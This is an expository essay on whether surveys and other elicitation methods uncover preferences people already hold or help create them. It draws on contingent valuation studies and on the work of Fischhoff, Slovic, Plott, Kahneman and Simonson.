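# Settled Values and Unformed Preferences: What Asking People What They Want Can Uncover

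## What it means to ask people what they want

Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or show what they want. Examples include surveys, interviews, laboratory tasks in which volunteers choose between two gambles, and clarifying questions shown to software users. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the answers show. A person may be reporting a preference she already held, or she may be forming one because somebody asked. If she is forming one, a slightly different question could have led her to a different answer. Psychologists have been gathering evidence on this since the late 1960s, and the dispute now extends from economic theory to how courts put a price on an oil spill.

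A woman who has driven to the same office for six years tells a colleague that she prefers the motorway to the river road. She would have expressed the same preference last month, or if the colleague had asked which road she avoids. Then a survey company asks what she would pay, as a one-time tax, to restore a wetland a thousand miles away that she has never seen. She gives a figure, but she probably didn't have one in mind before she was asked.

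*America's Wetland?* (Petrolia, Interis and Hwang, 2012) describes a 2011 survey of a national sample of 3,464 American adults about an estuary south and west of New Orleans. Of the respondents, 74% had never heard of the estuary, and 66% were not at all familiar with wetland loss in coastal Louisiana. In one version of the survey, respondents read about a single project that would restore half the land lost since 1956, at a price to their household drawn at random from nine amounts between $25 and $2,825. They could vote for the project, vote against it, or say they preferred not to vote. The researchers estimated from these votes that the average household would pay $1,751, counting only respondents who believed the survey would affect policy. Other respondents chose between two projects and no project, and their votes implied $909 for a project of the same scale. Part of the gap comes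 from the statistical method, since one with weaker assumptions lowers the $1,751 estimate to $1,026.

Fewer people voted yes as the price rose. Liberals voted yes more often than conservatives, and so did people who had already changed their habits for environmental reasons or who trusted the government agencies to carry out the work. So respondents brought their politics and a general concern for nature to the survey, but most of them can hardly have already had a preference between this project and $925, because they did not know that the place existed.

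### Preferences and the conditions economists put on them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. "She prefers the motorway to the river road" states a preference, but "she likes driving" does not. A basic value is a general and lasting concern from which a person may derive a preference about a particular case. A commuter who cares about safety might therefore form a preference about a road she has never driven. She might not if the safer road is also slower and she has never asked herself how much extra time she would accept for more safety.

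Her preference for the motorway is settled, meaning that she holds the ranking before anyone asks and would give it again if asked a different but equivalent question. If she has no such ranking, her preference is unformed. She then has to work out a ranking, and sometimes she cannot.

The standard theory of choice rules out unformed preferences. Its completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. If ≽ stands for "at least as good as", then for every A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A commuter with complete preferences can rank any two roads, including roads in cities she has never visited. Indifference counts as a ranking because it means she finds the two roads equally good, which is different from having no idea which is better.

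Transitivity requires that if she prefers the motorway to the river road, and the river road to the town centre, she also prefers the motorway to the town centre. The best-known argument for this condition is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She takes A to a dealer and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument works only if every swap remains worth some money to her no matter how many she has already made, and critics have questioned that assumption.

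Procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of asking to yield the same ranking. If a commuter chooses the motorway over another road, she should also value it more highly when asked what each road is worth to her. The condition is modelled on physical measurement. A shopkeeper can compare two parcels on a pan balance or weigh each on a sliding scale, and the same parcel will be heavier either way. A companion condition, description invariance, requires the commuter's ranking to stay the same whether she hears that the motorway gets her to work on time nine days in ten or late one day in ten.

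Nineteenth-century economists had a reason to expect completeness, the ability to rank every pair of options. They held that people choose whatever gives them more pleasure, and any two amounts of pleasure are either equal or one is larger. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and economists came to treat the ranking of options as the starting point, whatever its source. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of a book on economic decision-making, argues that completeness then lost its justification, because decision theorists no longer had an account of why a person should be able to rank every pair, and that they have been silent on the question since.

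The assumption nonetheless survived in economics. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes economists as differing from other social scientists in thinking that "stable, well-defined preferences" can explain most behaviour. On that assumption, asking people what they want only reveals preferences they already have, and need not involve their basic values. The commuter would already have ranked the wetland against $925 before the survey, just as she had ranked the roads.

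### Three umpires

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler laid out the possible views of preferences with an old joke about three baseball umpires, who call each pitch a ball or a strike. One says he calls them as he sees them. Another says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The psychologist Paul Slovic quotes the joke at the start of his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*.

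Three baseball umpires can illustrate three views of people's values. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says a pitch is nothing until he calls it, which corresponds to people commonly forming their values in the course of answering. Tversky and Thaler thought this last view best fitted the experiments they reviewed, and the theory of preference construction grew out of such experiments.

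Different questions can call for different accounts of what an answer reveals. The commuter knows which road she prefers. If her employer asks how much she cares about punctuality, she might report a real concern but overstate it. The wetland figure seems not to have existed until someone asked for it. Slovic himself limits the claim that asking helps construct preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments, careers and environments. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a related range of cases, including a middle region where people hold firm views on parts of a question but have never combined them.

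### Why the asker needs to know

If people already have the preference, a bad answer is a measurement error, and the asker can reduce it by rewording the question, giving respondents a reason to be honest, or averaging the answers of more people. These methods can't recover a preference that doesn't exist. In that case, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the answers that particular question produces.

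A study by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic shows that the preference people express can depend on how they are asked. It described two road safety programmes in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes that X would match Y at a cost of $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million, so the researchers could infer a choice from each reply. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured X. A minister who believes that the public has a preference here must conclude that at least one of the two methods measures it badly, and has no other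 way to find out which.

Environmental economists meet the problem most directly, through a method called contingent valuation. The researcher describes a change in a public good that nobody sells, such as clean air or a wetland, and asks people what they would pay for the change. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a common modern form, in which respondents say whether they would vote for the change at a stated cost. Contingent valuation treats the good as a whole, whereas researchers running a choice experiment break it into attributes and vary them. The European marine research project MARBEFES (2026) still draws this distinction in its guide for practitioners.

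Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed asking people to value unpriced things in 1947, and Robert Davis carried out the first known study using this method, called contingent valuation, in 1963. The method became controversial later. In 1989 an American appeals court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for the value people place on a resource just because it exists. Only surveys can measure this value, since people who never visit a place don't reveal how much they value it through anything they buy. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill that same year, consultants for Exxon compiled evidence that contingent valuation could not reliably measure such values. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded by convening an expert panel, which published guidelines in 1993. By 2011 researchers had produced at least 7,500 studies using contingent valuation and related methods.

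Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that people care a great deal about nature but deny that they hold those values in dollars. They order goods by how much practice people have at pricing them, from groceries (constant practice) through appliances, cars and houses to wilderness (none). Their most striking evidence is a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious various deaths were for society. One group compared each death with a standard loss of $1,000,000, and another with a standard loss of $10,000. Both groups gave nearly the same multiples of their standard. For a death from alcohol the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, which taken literally means $910,000 and $8,900. Yet across 34 causes of death the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but the result is what one would expect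 if people had a fairly firm sense of which deaths are worse and no dollar figure for any of them.

Defenders of the method can point to cases where it has worked tolerably well. In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein compared survey answers about goose hunting permits with real cash offers. The amount hunters said they would pay was close to an estimate based on their travel costs, while the price at which they said they would sell was about 60% above the price at which they actually sold. Gregory and colleagues cite comparisons in which different methods agree to within about 50% either way. But researchers can run these checks only where people trade the good or spend money to use it, and people are most likely to have settled preferences about such goods. The checks therefore provide the least support for surveys about something like a distant wetland, where policymakers have no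 other evidence. Johnston and colleagues emphasize question formats that make honest answers best for the respondent. These formats discourage people from shading their answers, but do little when someone has not formed a preference.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that if a survey builds the value anyway, its designers should work like architects, helping people lay out what matters to them and weigh the parts before arriving at a total. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made a similar point about medical consent. If a patient's wishes form while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to shape them, even though asking what the patient wants looks like deference. MacLean thought doctors should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient. Pollsters and market researchers face the same difficulty, as do developers who train AI systems on people's ratings or build AI agents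 that take instructions from users.

### Missing, unstated and changed preferences

People may give one answer in March and another in June because they have no preference, because they have one but cannot state it, or because their preference has changed. A changed answer therefore does not prove that they had no preference to begin with.

People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. The journalist Jonathan Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reported a YouGov poll in which 9% of Britons wanted to repeal that law and 9% wanted to keep it, although it does not exist. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The other 82% offered no opinion, so people do not always invent one when asked. Wording can also shape answers about real laws that people know little about. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the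 USA Patriot Act, which was unfamiliar to most of the public. The share of people on each side changed a great deal with the wording, because respondents searched the question for cues. People can also lack a preference between options they understand well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

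A person who cannot state a preference may still have one. She may need to reflect, or to notice what follows from things she already thinks. *Marginal Utility Matters* describes a worker comparing two jobs, one with a higher salary and a longer commute. The choice seems hard until she sees that the extra salary amounts to a trivial hourly wage for the extra driving. Reflection settles her choice between these two jobs, but she may still be unable to say what hourly rate would have tempted her.

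Preferences that change are a separate case, because the person had a preference both before and after the change. Someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and comes to like another brand better. Someone else buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities, and stops when she no longer believes it, though she still wants healthy teeth as much as before.

Researchers have some ways to tell these cases apart. If a person gives contradictory answers to two equivalent questions within ten minutes, her tastes probably haven't changed. If she is unsure but would reach the same ranking however she thought the question through, she already had a ranking to find. If her ranking would depend on how she thought it through, she had none until she did so. But a person can think a question through for the first time only once, so researchers usually ask different groups different questions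 and use the difference in their answers to infer what any one person would have done.

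## Fischhoff's three accounts of what people know about their own values

Fischhoff's interest in half-formed preferences goes back to his work around 1980 with Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein. They called some values labile, meaning that the values people express shift easily with how they are asked. In a chapter later reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988), they described an "article of faith" among researchers who study values, choices and attitudes. These researchers believed that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are, even if they have never put those opinions into words or numbers, and that careful questioning can bring them out. They also believed that the questions only direct attention to the topic.

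The three psychologists thought this belief fails when people don't know what they want. An elicitor can then confuse the respondent, which adds random error. She can hint at a correct answer, perhaps with a list of dollar amounts that starts at $50, and so push everyone's answers in the same direction. Or she can imply that a sensible person would have a clear and coherent opinion, and so draw out a more extreme judgement than the respondent's views support. This last distortion may be hard to notice, since a firm answer looks like a good measurement.

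*Measuring Labile Values*, a technical report on the same research, divides decision making into working out what one wants and then working out how to get it. Researchers had mostly taken the first part for granted. As a remedy, the psychologists proposed an interactive procedure in which the interviewer openly helps the respondent create and express her values. They did not promise that even great care would remove every inconsistency.

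### Three assumptions about what there is to elicit

In a 1991 *American Psychologist* article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", Fischhoff compared disciplines that ask people about their values. He argued that researchers start from different assumptions about what people have to report, and that these assumptions determine what they count as an error. He called the three positions articulated values, basic values and partial perspectives.

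On the articulated-values position, people have already worked out most of their values for specific questions, while on the basic-values position they lack most specific preferences until they work them out. The names can mislead because "basic values" sounds more solid.

The articulated-values position holds that people already have an answer to any question the researcher asks clearly enough. Pollsters and attitude researchers usually work on this assumption. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, traces attitude research to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli such as weights and lights produce sensations. A person lifting a weight feels how heavy it is before anyone asks her for a number, and attitude researchers similarly assume that she has an opinion about a law before they ask for it. On this view, a bad answer is a measurement error,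 which calls for better wording and larger samples.

Economists have also assumed that people already have preferences, but they have trusted people less to state them. According to *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume that grew out of a symposium at Berkeley, economists have mostly rejected elicitation and instead inferred preferences from what people choose. Psychologists, who tend to think that preferences depend on context, made asking people their main method.

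Some economists think surveys can work if respondents have a reason to be honest. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina develop this view in a paper in *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They call a survey question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers might influence what a government or business does, and cares about the outcome. Economic theory then predicts how she will answer, and under some question formats her best strategy is to tell the truth. If the question is inconsequential, every answer serves her equally well, so the theory can't predict which she will give. They add that a respondent who reads an implausibly low price may substitute the price she expects to pay without saying so. Her answers to two versions of a survey could then look contradictory even though her preferences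 had not changed.

On the basic-values position, people hold a few general values and infer the rest. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations. They have to look for cues as they infer, and the people supplying those cues may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. Decision analysts work on this assumption when they help a client list her objectives, judge each option against them and combine the judgements. Some health researchers make a similar distinction. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* treats personal values as at least minimally consistent and stable, and preferences as more fluid, because people construct them as they learn about their options.

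On this view, the main error is an incomplete inference. The respondent answers before she has thought of everything that matters to her, or the interviewer has drawn her attention to one consideration but not another. Better wording alone won't fix that, so the method has to be slower and more interactive. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, describe a "public value forum" that combines focus groups with a structured scoring of objectives. They held two forums with members of the West German public to find out which values should guide long-term energy policy.

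The two positions lead to opposite advice about whether to ask people for a total value or for the values of its parts. Gregory and colleagues report that economists faced with evidence that people construct their preferences mostly replied that a person's overall valuation can be trusted but their separate valuations of the components cannot. That makes sense if the person already has an overall value in mind. Gregory and colleagues support starting from the parts by citing a review by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple combinations of people's judgements about parts accurately predict the value of the whole in cases where that value is known. However, an analyst who chooses the parts also influences the total.

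A partial perspective lies between these positions. Suppose a shopkeeper hears that his town may close the high street to cars. As a father he wants the street closed, and as a shopkeeper he wants customers to be able to park. Both views are stable, but he has never weighed one against the other. He will sound like a supporter of the plan if asked about child safety and an opponent if asked about local business. A researcher who asks only one of these questions could mistake part of his view for the whole. To avoid this, the researcher can ask from several angles, show him his answers together and let him try to reconcile them. If he can't, the finding is that his views conflict.

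No discipline seems as closely associated with this position as pollsters are with the articulated one, though behavioural decision researchers, who study how people choose in practice, often find people in this state. Fischhoff's *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (1997) reported that people in a project for the EPA understood in general that their budgets limit what they can give to environmental causes, but had difficulty applying this to specific cases. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* describes a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, who rated how much various things would matter in their medical care. Living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both received a median rating of 10 out of 10. Some of the ratings were almost unrelated to the treatment the patients said they would prefer. The patients may have had firm views on each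 goal but no view on how to trade one against another. However, the ratings didn't require them to make that trade-off, so a patient with a settled choice between longer life and more comfort could have given the same ratings.

### When people are likely to have an answer ready

Fischhoff also listed conditions that favour articulated values, including personal familiarity, personal consequences, public discussion, outcomes that are few and easy to compare, and outcomes that people have already experienced. There is a plausible reason for each condition, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

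Familiarity with a good gives a person time and opportunities to think about what it is worth to her. Someone who has bought coffee every week for ten years has compared brands, regretted some purchases and changed her mind, while few people have ever put a value on an estuary. Laboratory experiments have tested this condition most directly, by giving people practice with unfamiliar goods.

Personal consequences give someone a motive to think, because she will have to live with the result. The consequentiality that Carson, Groves and Machina discuss is different, because it gives a respondent a reason to answer carefully but no earlier occasion to form a view. People can also face high stakes in an unfamiliar choice, as when a patient chooses between two operations for the first time. Studies of markets offer some evidence about the effect of stakes alone.

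Public discussion lets people hear arguments they would not have thought of and try out their own views on others, but it can also supply them with slogans. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* reports little evidence that reflection changed people's preferences between states of health, though a minority may have developed theirs during the exercise. Because a discussion in a research session is a poor substitute for years of public argument, this finding is only weak evidence against the condition.

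People have less to combine when a choice has few consequences. This condition has better support than most. Gregory and colleagues cite research in which people simplified more as the options became more complex, and other work in which people used fewer pieces of information than they said they did. Comparable consequences also help, because a person can set one directly against another. Someone choosing between two job offers that differ only in salary doesn't have to decide how much money their time is worth. When descriptions are incomplete, people rely on whatever they can compare. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Douglas McPhillamy, people gave a feature more weight when it was the only one clearly described for every option.

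People learn what an outcome is like by experiencing it, but researchers who value health states for medical spending decisions often have to ask people who lack that experience. *A new method for valuing health* describes how respondents must imagine living in abstractly described states that they have probably never been in, sometimes for a stated number of years. They may concentrate on a few of the symptoms to make the task manageable, and some combinations of symptoms seem impossible to them.

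These conditions tend to occur together, which makes the list hard to test as a whole. Groceries are familiar, simple, comparable and already tasted, so steady preferences about them wouldn't show which of these features made the preferences steady. The conditions also aren't weighted, so the list gives no prediction for the surgical patient, whose choice has enormous personal consequences but is unfamiliar, complex and outside her experience.

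### From basic values to a vote on a river

Fischhoff's 2005 chapter breaks any evaluation into four tasks: specifying the question, understanding its terms, deriving a value for that question from more basic values, and expressing the value in a form others can use. Two careful people who care about the same things can diverge at any of these tasks.

Suppose Ana and Ruth live in the same town and must vote on a river cleanup that would cost each household $120 a year. Both care about people's health, wildlife and their own household's money. As Morton explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, decision analysts typically calculate an option's value by adding up its scores on separate attributes. Ana and Ruth both score each attribute from 0 to 100, and give health a weight of 0.4 and wildlife and money 0.3 each. They also agree that the cleanup would raise the health score by 10 points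 and the wildlife score by 20, so its benefits come to 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 10 points.

They still have to score the $120. Ana thinks of it as coming out of the $300 a year she sets aside for good causes, so it uses up 40% of her money scale. Ruth compares it with the $2,400 she has left each year after paying her bills, so it uses up 5% of hers.

Ana: 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2

Ruth: 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

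Ana votes no and Ruth votes yes, and neither has miscalculated or betrayed a value. They agreed that money matters as much as wildlife, but they never said how much of each. A good decision analyst would notice this and ask Ruth whether losing the whole $2,400 would be no worse than seeing the river's wildlife go from its best state to its worst. Ruth might decide that it would be far worse and give money more weight, but that would be a new judgement that her basic values did not contain.

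The other tasks leave room for disagreement too. If Ruth gave the cleanup only one chance in ten of working, its expected benefit would fall to 1 point and she would also vote no. In *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (1999), Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick describe how people who misunderstand or mistrust an offer evaluate a different one, as Ruth would here. Ana might also remember that a factory polluted the river and feel that its owners should pay. Gregory and colleagues suspect that blame strongly affects what people would pay to repair environmental damage, although compensation law treats it as irrelevant. If the survey asked for a dollar figure instead of a vote, both women would also have to convert their totals into money, and they might do so differently.

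People who agree in general terms may also have different reasons for doing so. *Exploring Community-Dwelling Older Adults' Considerations About Values and Preferences* analyses interviews with 26 people in Sweden who ranked cards naming things that might matter at the end of life. People whose rankings suggested similar priorities could give quite different reasons why an issue mattered to them. Two such people might well want different things from a doctor in a situation the cards did not mention.

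### Reading too much and reading too little

Fischhoff warned that a researcher's assumptions can lead her to read too much or too little into people's answers. A researcher who assumes that people have articulated values is more likely to read too much into them. She may enter a figure that her own questionnaire helped produce into a cost-benefit analysis, where nobody can distinguish it from a market price. The public may then pay for a project it would have rejected after more thought, or lose one it would have wanted. *Knowing What You Want* adds that the respondents themselves may be harmed. They may treat their answers as a guide to what they should do next, and stop developing views that still needed work. This could matter a great deal for a patient who records her wishes about life support.

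Health economists have a similar dispute. *Preferences as fairness judgments* criticises the idea that a representative internet survey can establish what a population wants from its health services. Respondents would face an enormous mental burden if they had to rank every alternative completely and consistently in every context.

A researcher who assumes people have only basic values may read too little into what they say. An official who believes the public has no real opinion about a river may leave the decision to experts and ignore residents' long-held objections. An interviewer who treats a settled preference as unformed may talk someone out of it by raising considerations she had already weighed and dismissed. Carson, Groves and Machina are surprised that many economists would ignore survey answers altogether when businesses and governments spend billions of dollars a year collecting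 them. They think discarding the answers and taking them at face value are both likely to be wrong in many cases.

Reading too little into people's answers is easier to notice than reading too much. If an agency ignores what residents have said for years, the residents can complain. Someone whose preference took shape during a survey has no earlier opinion to compare it with, and may sincerely defend the result as her own. This is a reason to worry more about reading too much into answers when a topic is new, and too little when people have lived with it for a long time.

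### Can data tell the three positions apart?

Contradictory answers don't prove that people lack articulated values, because each contradiction has several possible explanations. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing by cleaning up the lakes in a small area of Ontario as by cleaning up all the lakes in the province. They concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which a small cause provides nearly as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest instead that the residents had no well-defined monetary value for the lakes. Carson, Groves and Machina's more general explanation for answers that ignore quantity is that some respondents don't believe anyone can deliver the good in any amount, so the amount offered makes no difference to them. Of these explanations, only the one from Gregory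 and colleagues requires that people lack a preference. Fischhoff's EPA project also studied this insensitivity to quantity, and he reported that the results were inconsistent with several of the common explanations.

People may also have steady values but express them inconsistently. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) attributes some of this inconsistency to the way people turn an inner evaluation into a mark on a response scale. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues asked people to choose between apartments and also to rate each apartment's attractiveness. The choices and ratings sometimes implied opposite rankings, because the attribute that people considered more important influenced their choices more than their ratings. In a model that allows for this difference, the value people placed on each attribute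 stayed the same across both tasks.

Mellers and colleagues show that a reversal does not prove that people have no stable values. But in their account, only the values of the parts stay constant, while the way people combine them changes with the task. That seems closer to a partial perspective than to an articulated value for a whole apartment. A defender of articulated values could reply that choosing and rating are different activities, and that only the choice expresses what a person wants. The apartment data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what should count as a person's preference.

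Consistent answers are ambiguous as well. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomized trial with seriously ill hospital patients. The researchers encouraged one group to deliberate about life-sustaining treatment in four scenarios and made the other group answer intuitively. The two groups' preferences did not differ. Perhaps the patients already knew what they wanted, so deliberating made no difference. Or perhaps deliberating did not help them connect their values to the treatments, and both groups relied on the same first impression.

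The three positions predict different results for a particular question. If people have articulated values, the gaps between their answers to equivalent versions of the question should shrink once the researcher clears up misunderstandings and gives them a reason to answer honestly. If they have only basic values, the gaps should remain until they have worked through the trade-offs, and their final answers should depend on which considerations came up along the way. If they have partial perspectives, their answers should be steady within each angle and change when the angle changes. A defender of any position can still explain away contrary results, by blaming a persistent gap on an undetected misunderstanding or a missing gap on cues that both versions shared. As claims about people's values in general, then, the positions are mostly assumptions that researchers bring to their data. They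 are easier to test on one topic at a time, although even then the results may differ between people. In the research on health states, a minority seemed to be forming preferences while most people's preferences hardly changed.

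## Whether preferences are discovered, constructed or inherent

Fischhoff's positions are about what people have in mind before anyone asks. Economists and psychologists also disagree about what happens as people work out an answer and live with the result. People may construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, or discover through practice one they already had. Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, thinks people have lasting dispositions to like some things and dislike others, and that these dispositions show most clearly when people try the things themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued that people who name a dollar figure for a public cause are often expressing how they feel about it rather than a preference.

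### How people build an answer

Slovic's theory that people construct their preferences grew partly out of preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. He concluded that people have no "master list" to consult on hard questions, so they use strategies to arrive at an answer, and different questions encourage different strategies.

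One strategy is anchoring and adjustment, in which a person starts from a number in front of her and moves away from it, often not far enough. Suppose someone asks her the lowest price at which she would sell a ticket with one chance in four of winning $40. She may start at $40 and come down because the odds are poor. In a 1968 study, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that the prices people put on gambles they liked depended mostly on the amount they could win, while people's choices between gambles depended more on the chances of winning and losing.

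Slovic explains the difference by compatibility, meaning that a feature gets more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people setting a price give more weight to dollar prizes. He and two colleagues tested this by replacing some cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Eric Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at each piece of information about a gamble. When people reversed their preferences, they had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing. When they didn't reverse, the shares differed little. These recordings are better evidence of construction than a reversal alone, because they show people drawing on different information for each answer. But a person could also have a ranking and lose sight of it while working out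 a price.

Another strategy is to rely on the most prominent attribute. In a 1975 study, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home run totals, until both seemed equally good. In a later session, they chose between the matched options. Indifferent participants should have picked each option about equally often, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the attribute they thought more important. That attribute gave them a reason they could defend. The same strategy would explain why most people in the Israeli road safety study chose the programme that saved more lives, although very few of the matching answers favoured it.

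People also ignore features that the options share, dismiss small differences, or bring in an extra consideration that favours one side. One option may then look at least as good as the other in every respect, and the choice feels easy. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, goes further and suggests that people have many goals they cannot measure on one scale, so there may be nothing for them to maximise.

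With so many strategies to choose from, a psychologist could explain almost any answer after the fact. Compatibility and prominence are more useful than the rest because they predict which attribute people will weigh more heavily for each kind of question.

### Archaeologists and architects

If people construct their values while answering, the person asking helps build those values. Gregory and colleagues contrast architects, who build something they can defend, with archaeologists, who carefully uncover what is already there. An archaeologist can damage or misread an object, but her account of it can be right or wrong because the object already exists. An architect has no existing object to describe, so she has to justify the way she built.

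They therefore set standards for the process. A survey about nature should let people express many kinds of value, keep refusals rare, leave out considerations that the law excludes, and not require respondents to master the science. It should also ask a question that fits the decision. After a factory pollutes a lake, American law makes the polluter pay, so asking residents what they would pay limits the answer to what they can afford. Some people also object to the question itself. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to give an amount or said zero, even though they valued the improvement highly on other scales.

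Gregory and colleagues propose a method from decision analysis and illustrate it with a pollution spill in Lake Michigan. The analyst brings together three to ten groups of three to seven people each, chosen to cover the range of local opinion, and asks what matters to them about the damage. Dead fish might matter because they make a beach ugly, because fishing crews lose work, or because the lake loses genetic diversity. Experts supply the facts about each effect.

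Each group then scores and weights the effects, much as Ana and Ruth did for the river cleanup. This time the analyst fixes the range for each score in advance, such as from no dead fish per acre of beach to the largest number anyone expects, and checks that the weights are consistent. If a group says the full range on beaches matters twice as much as the full range on jobs, and jobs four times as much as diversity, then beaches should matter eight times as much as diversity. Adding up the weighted scores makes sense only if the value of one effect does not depend on the level of another, so the analyst has to check for that too.

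To turn the total into money, the analyst needs an effect with a known price. Suppose losing a ton of fish costs a fishery $3,000 and adds 2 points to the damage score. A point is then worth $1,500, and damage of 400 points comes to $600,000. The analyst would want several such conversions, because if she relied on one, any error in it would carry through to the dollar figure. She then varies the scores and weights to see which change the total most, and goes back to the groups to discuss those.

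When they proposed the method, Gregory and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to put a dollar value on nature. They expected some people to find such scoring repugnant, and they conceded that the method would influence people's values, as every method does. Its advantage is that anyone can inspect the record of what the groups considered. However, the analyst may also ask groups whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. If the analyst is supposed to uncover values people already hold, this tampers with the evidence. It can be defended as negotiation if the analyst is helping people construct their values, but then the figure is partly a settlement among the groups.

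### Plott's route from impulse to considered choice

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott (1996) argues that people discover their preferences. He assumes that each person has coherent preferences, but that her choices may not reveal them at first. He describes three stages. In the first, the task is new and she responds on impulse. She is trying to get what she wants, but she notices only part of the situation, so the setting can easily sway her. In the second, with practice and enough at stake, her choices become steadier and more considered, and come to reflect her underlying preferences. In the third, she also takes into account that other people are choosing sensibly, which matters in a market or a committee, where her results depend on their choices.

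A newcomer to second-hand bicycle auctions might bid high because the seller mentioned a high price. After winning two bicycles that she rarely rides, she has a better idea of what a bicycle is worth to her. Later, she learns to predict when other bidders will drop out.

On this account, practice shows people what their choices lead to, and incentives give them a reason to pay attention. Repetition alone may have little effect. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites an experiment in which a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles became less common when people saw how their gambles turned out, but not when they only repeated the task. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* tests the related prediction that people become more sensitive to probabilities when they face similar decisions repeatedly, learn the results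 and have good reason to reflect. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) calls the overall evidence for the hypothesis mixed, though it cites several experiments in which choices became more rational with experience.

More rational choices are not always evidence that people have discovered their preferences. Delaney and colleagues distinguish learning about the circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. A bidder who stops overpaying, for example, may have learned only how the auction works.

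Kahneman published a reply to Plott in the same year. According to Sugden (2024), *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, his main objection was that Plott used rationality to explain consistent choices and psychology to explain only the mistakes. Kahneman compared this with studying eyesight by explaining only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same cue helps them judge distance well in ordinary conditions, so accurate sight needs an explanation as much as the illusion does. By the same argument, if practice makes people's choices coherent, Plott still has to explain how.

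Kahneman nevertheless thought that people sometimes recognise one of their conflicting answers as more truly their own. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he recalled asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, but would buy one after losing the cash. People asked about the cash first said yes to both. He took this to mean that they trusted the broader view of their finances more. But he had also shown people that they chose differently between the same two public health programmes depending on whether he described the results as lives saved or lives lost. These people were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt more like their own.

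Both observations were informal, but they suggest that reflection can resolve some contradictions in a direction that people recognise as theirs, and leave others unresolved. Sugden is more sceptical. He and his colleagues found that violations of the standard theory often persisted when people gained repeated, paid experience, and he doubts that people have a true self whose preferences an adviser could look for.

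### Simonson's inherent preferences

Simonson accepts that context affects choices, but thinks psychologists generalized too far from this. In a 2008 article he argued that much of the evidence for construction shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper who doesn't know how firm a pillow she needs may buy the medium one because it is between soft and firm. If the shop removed the soft pillows, she might buy a different one. Her choice from the labels doesn't show how well she will sleep on the pillow. Simonson also pointed out that some of the best-known demonstrations used unusual tasks, which may have made construction look more common than it is.

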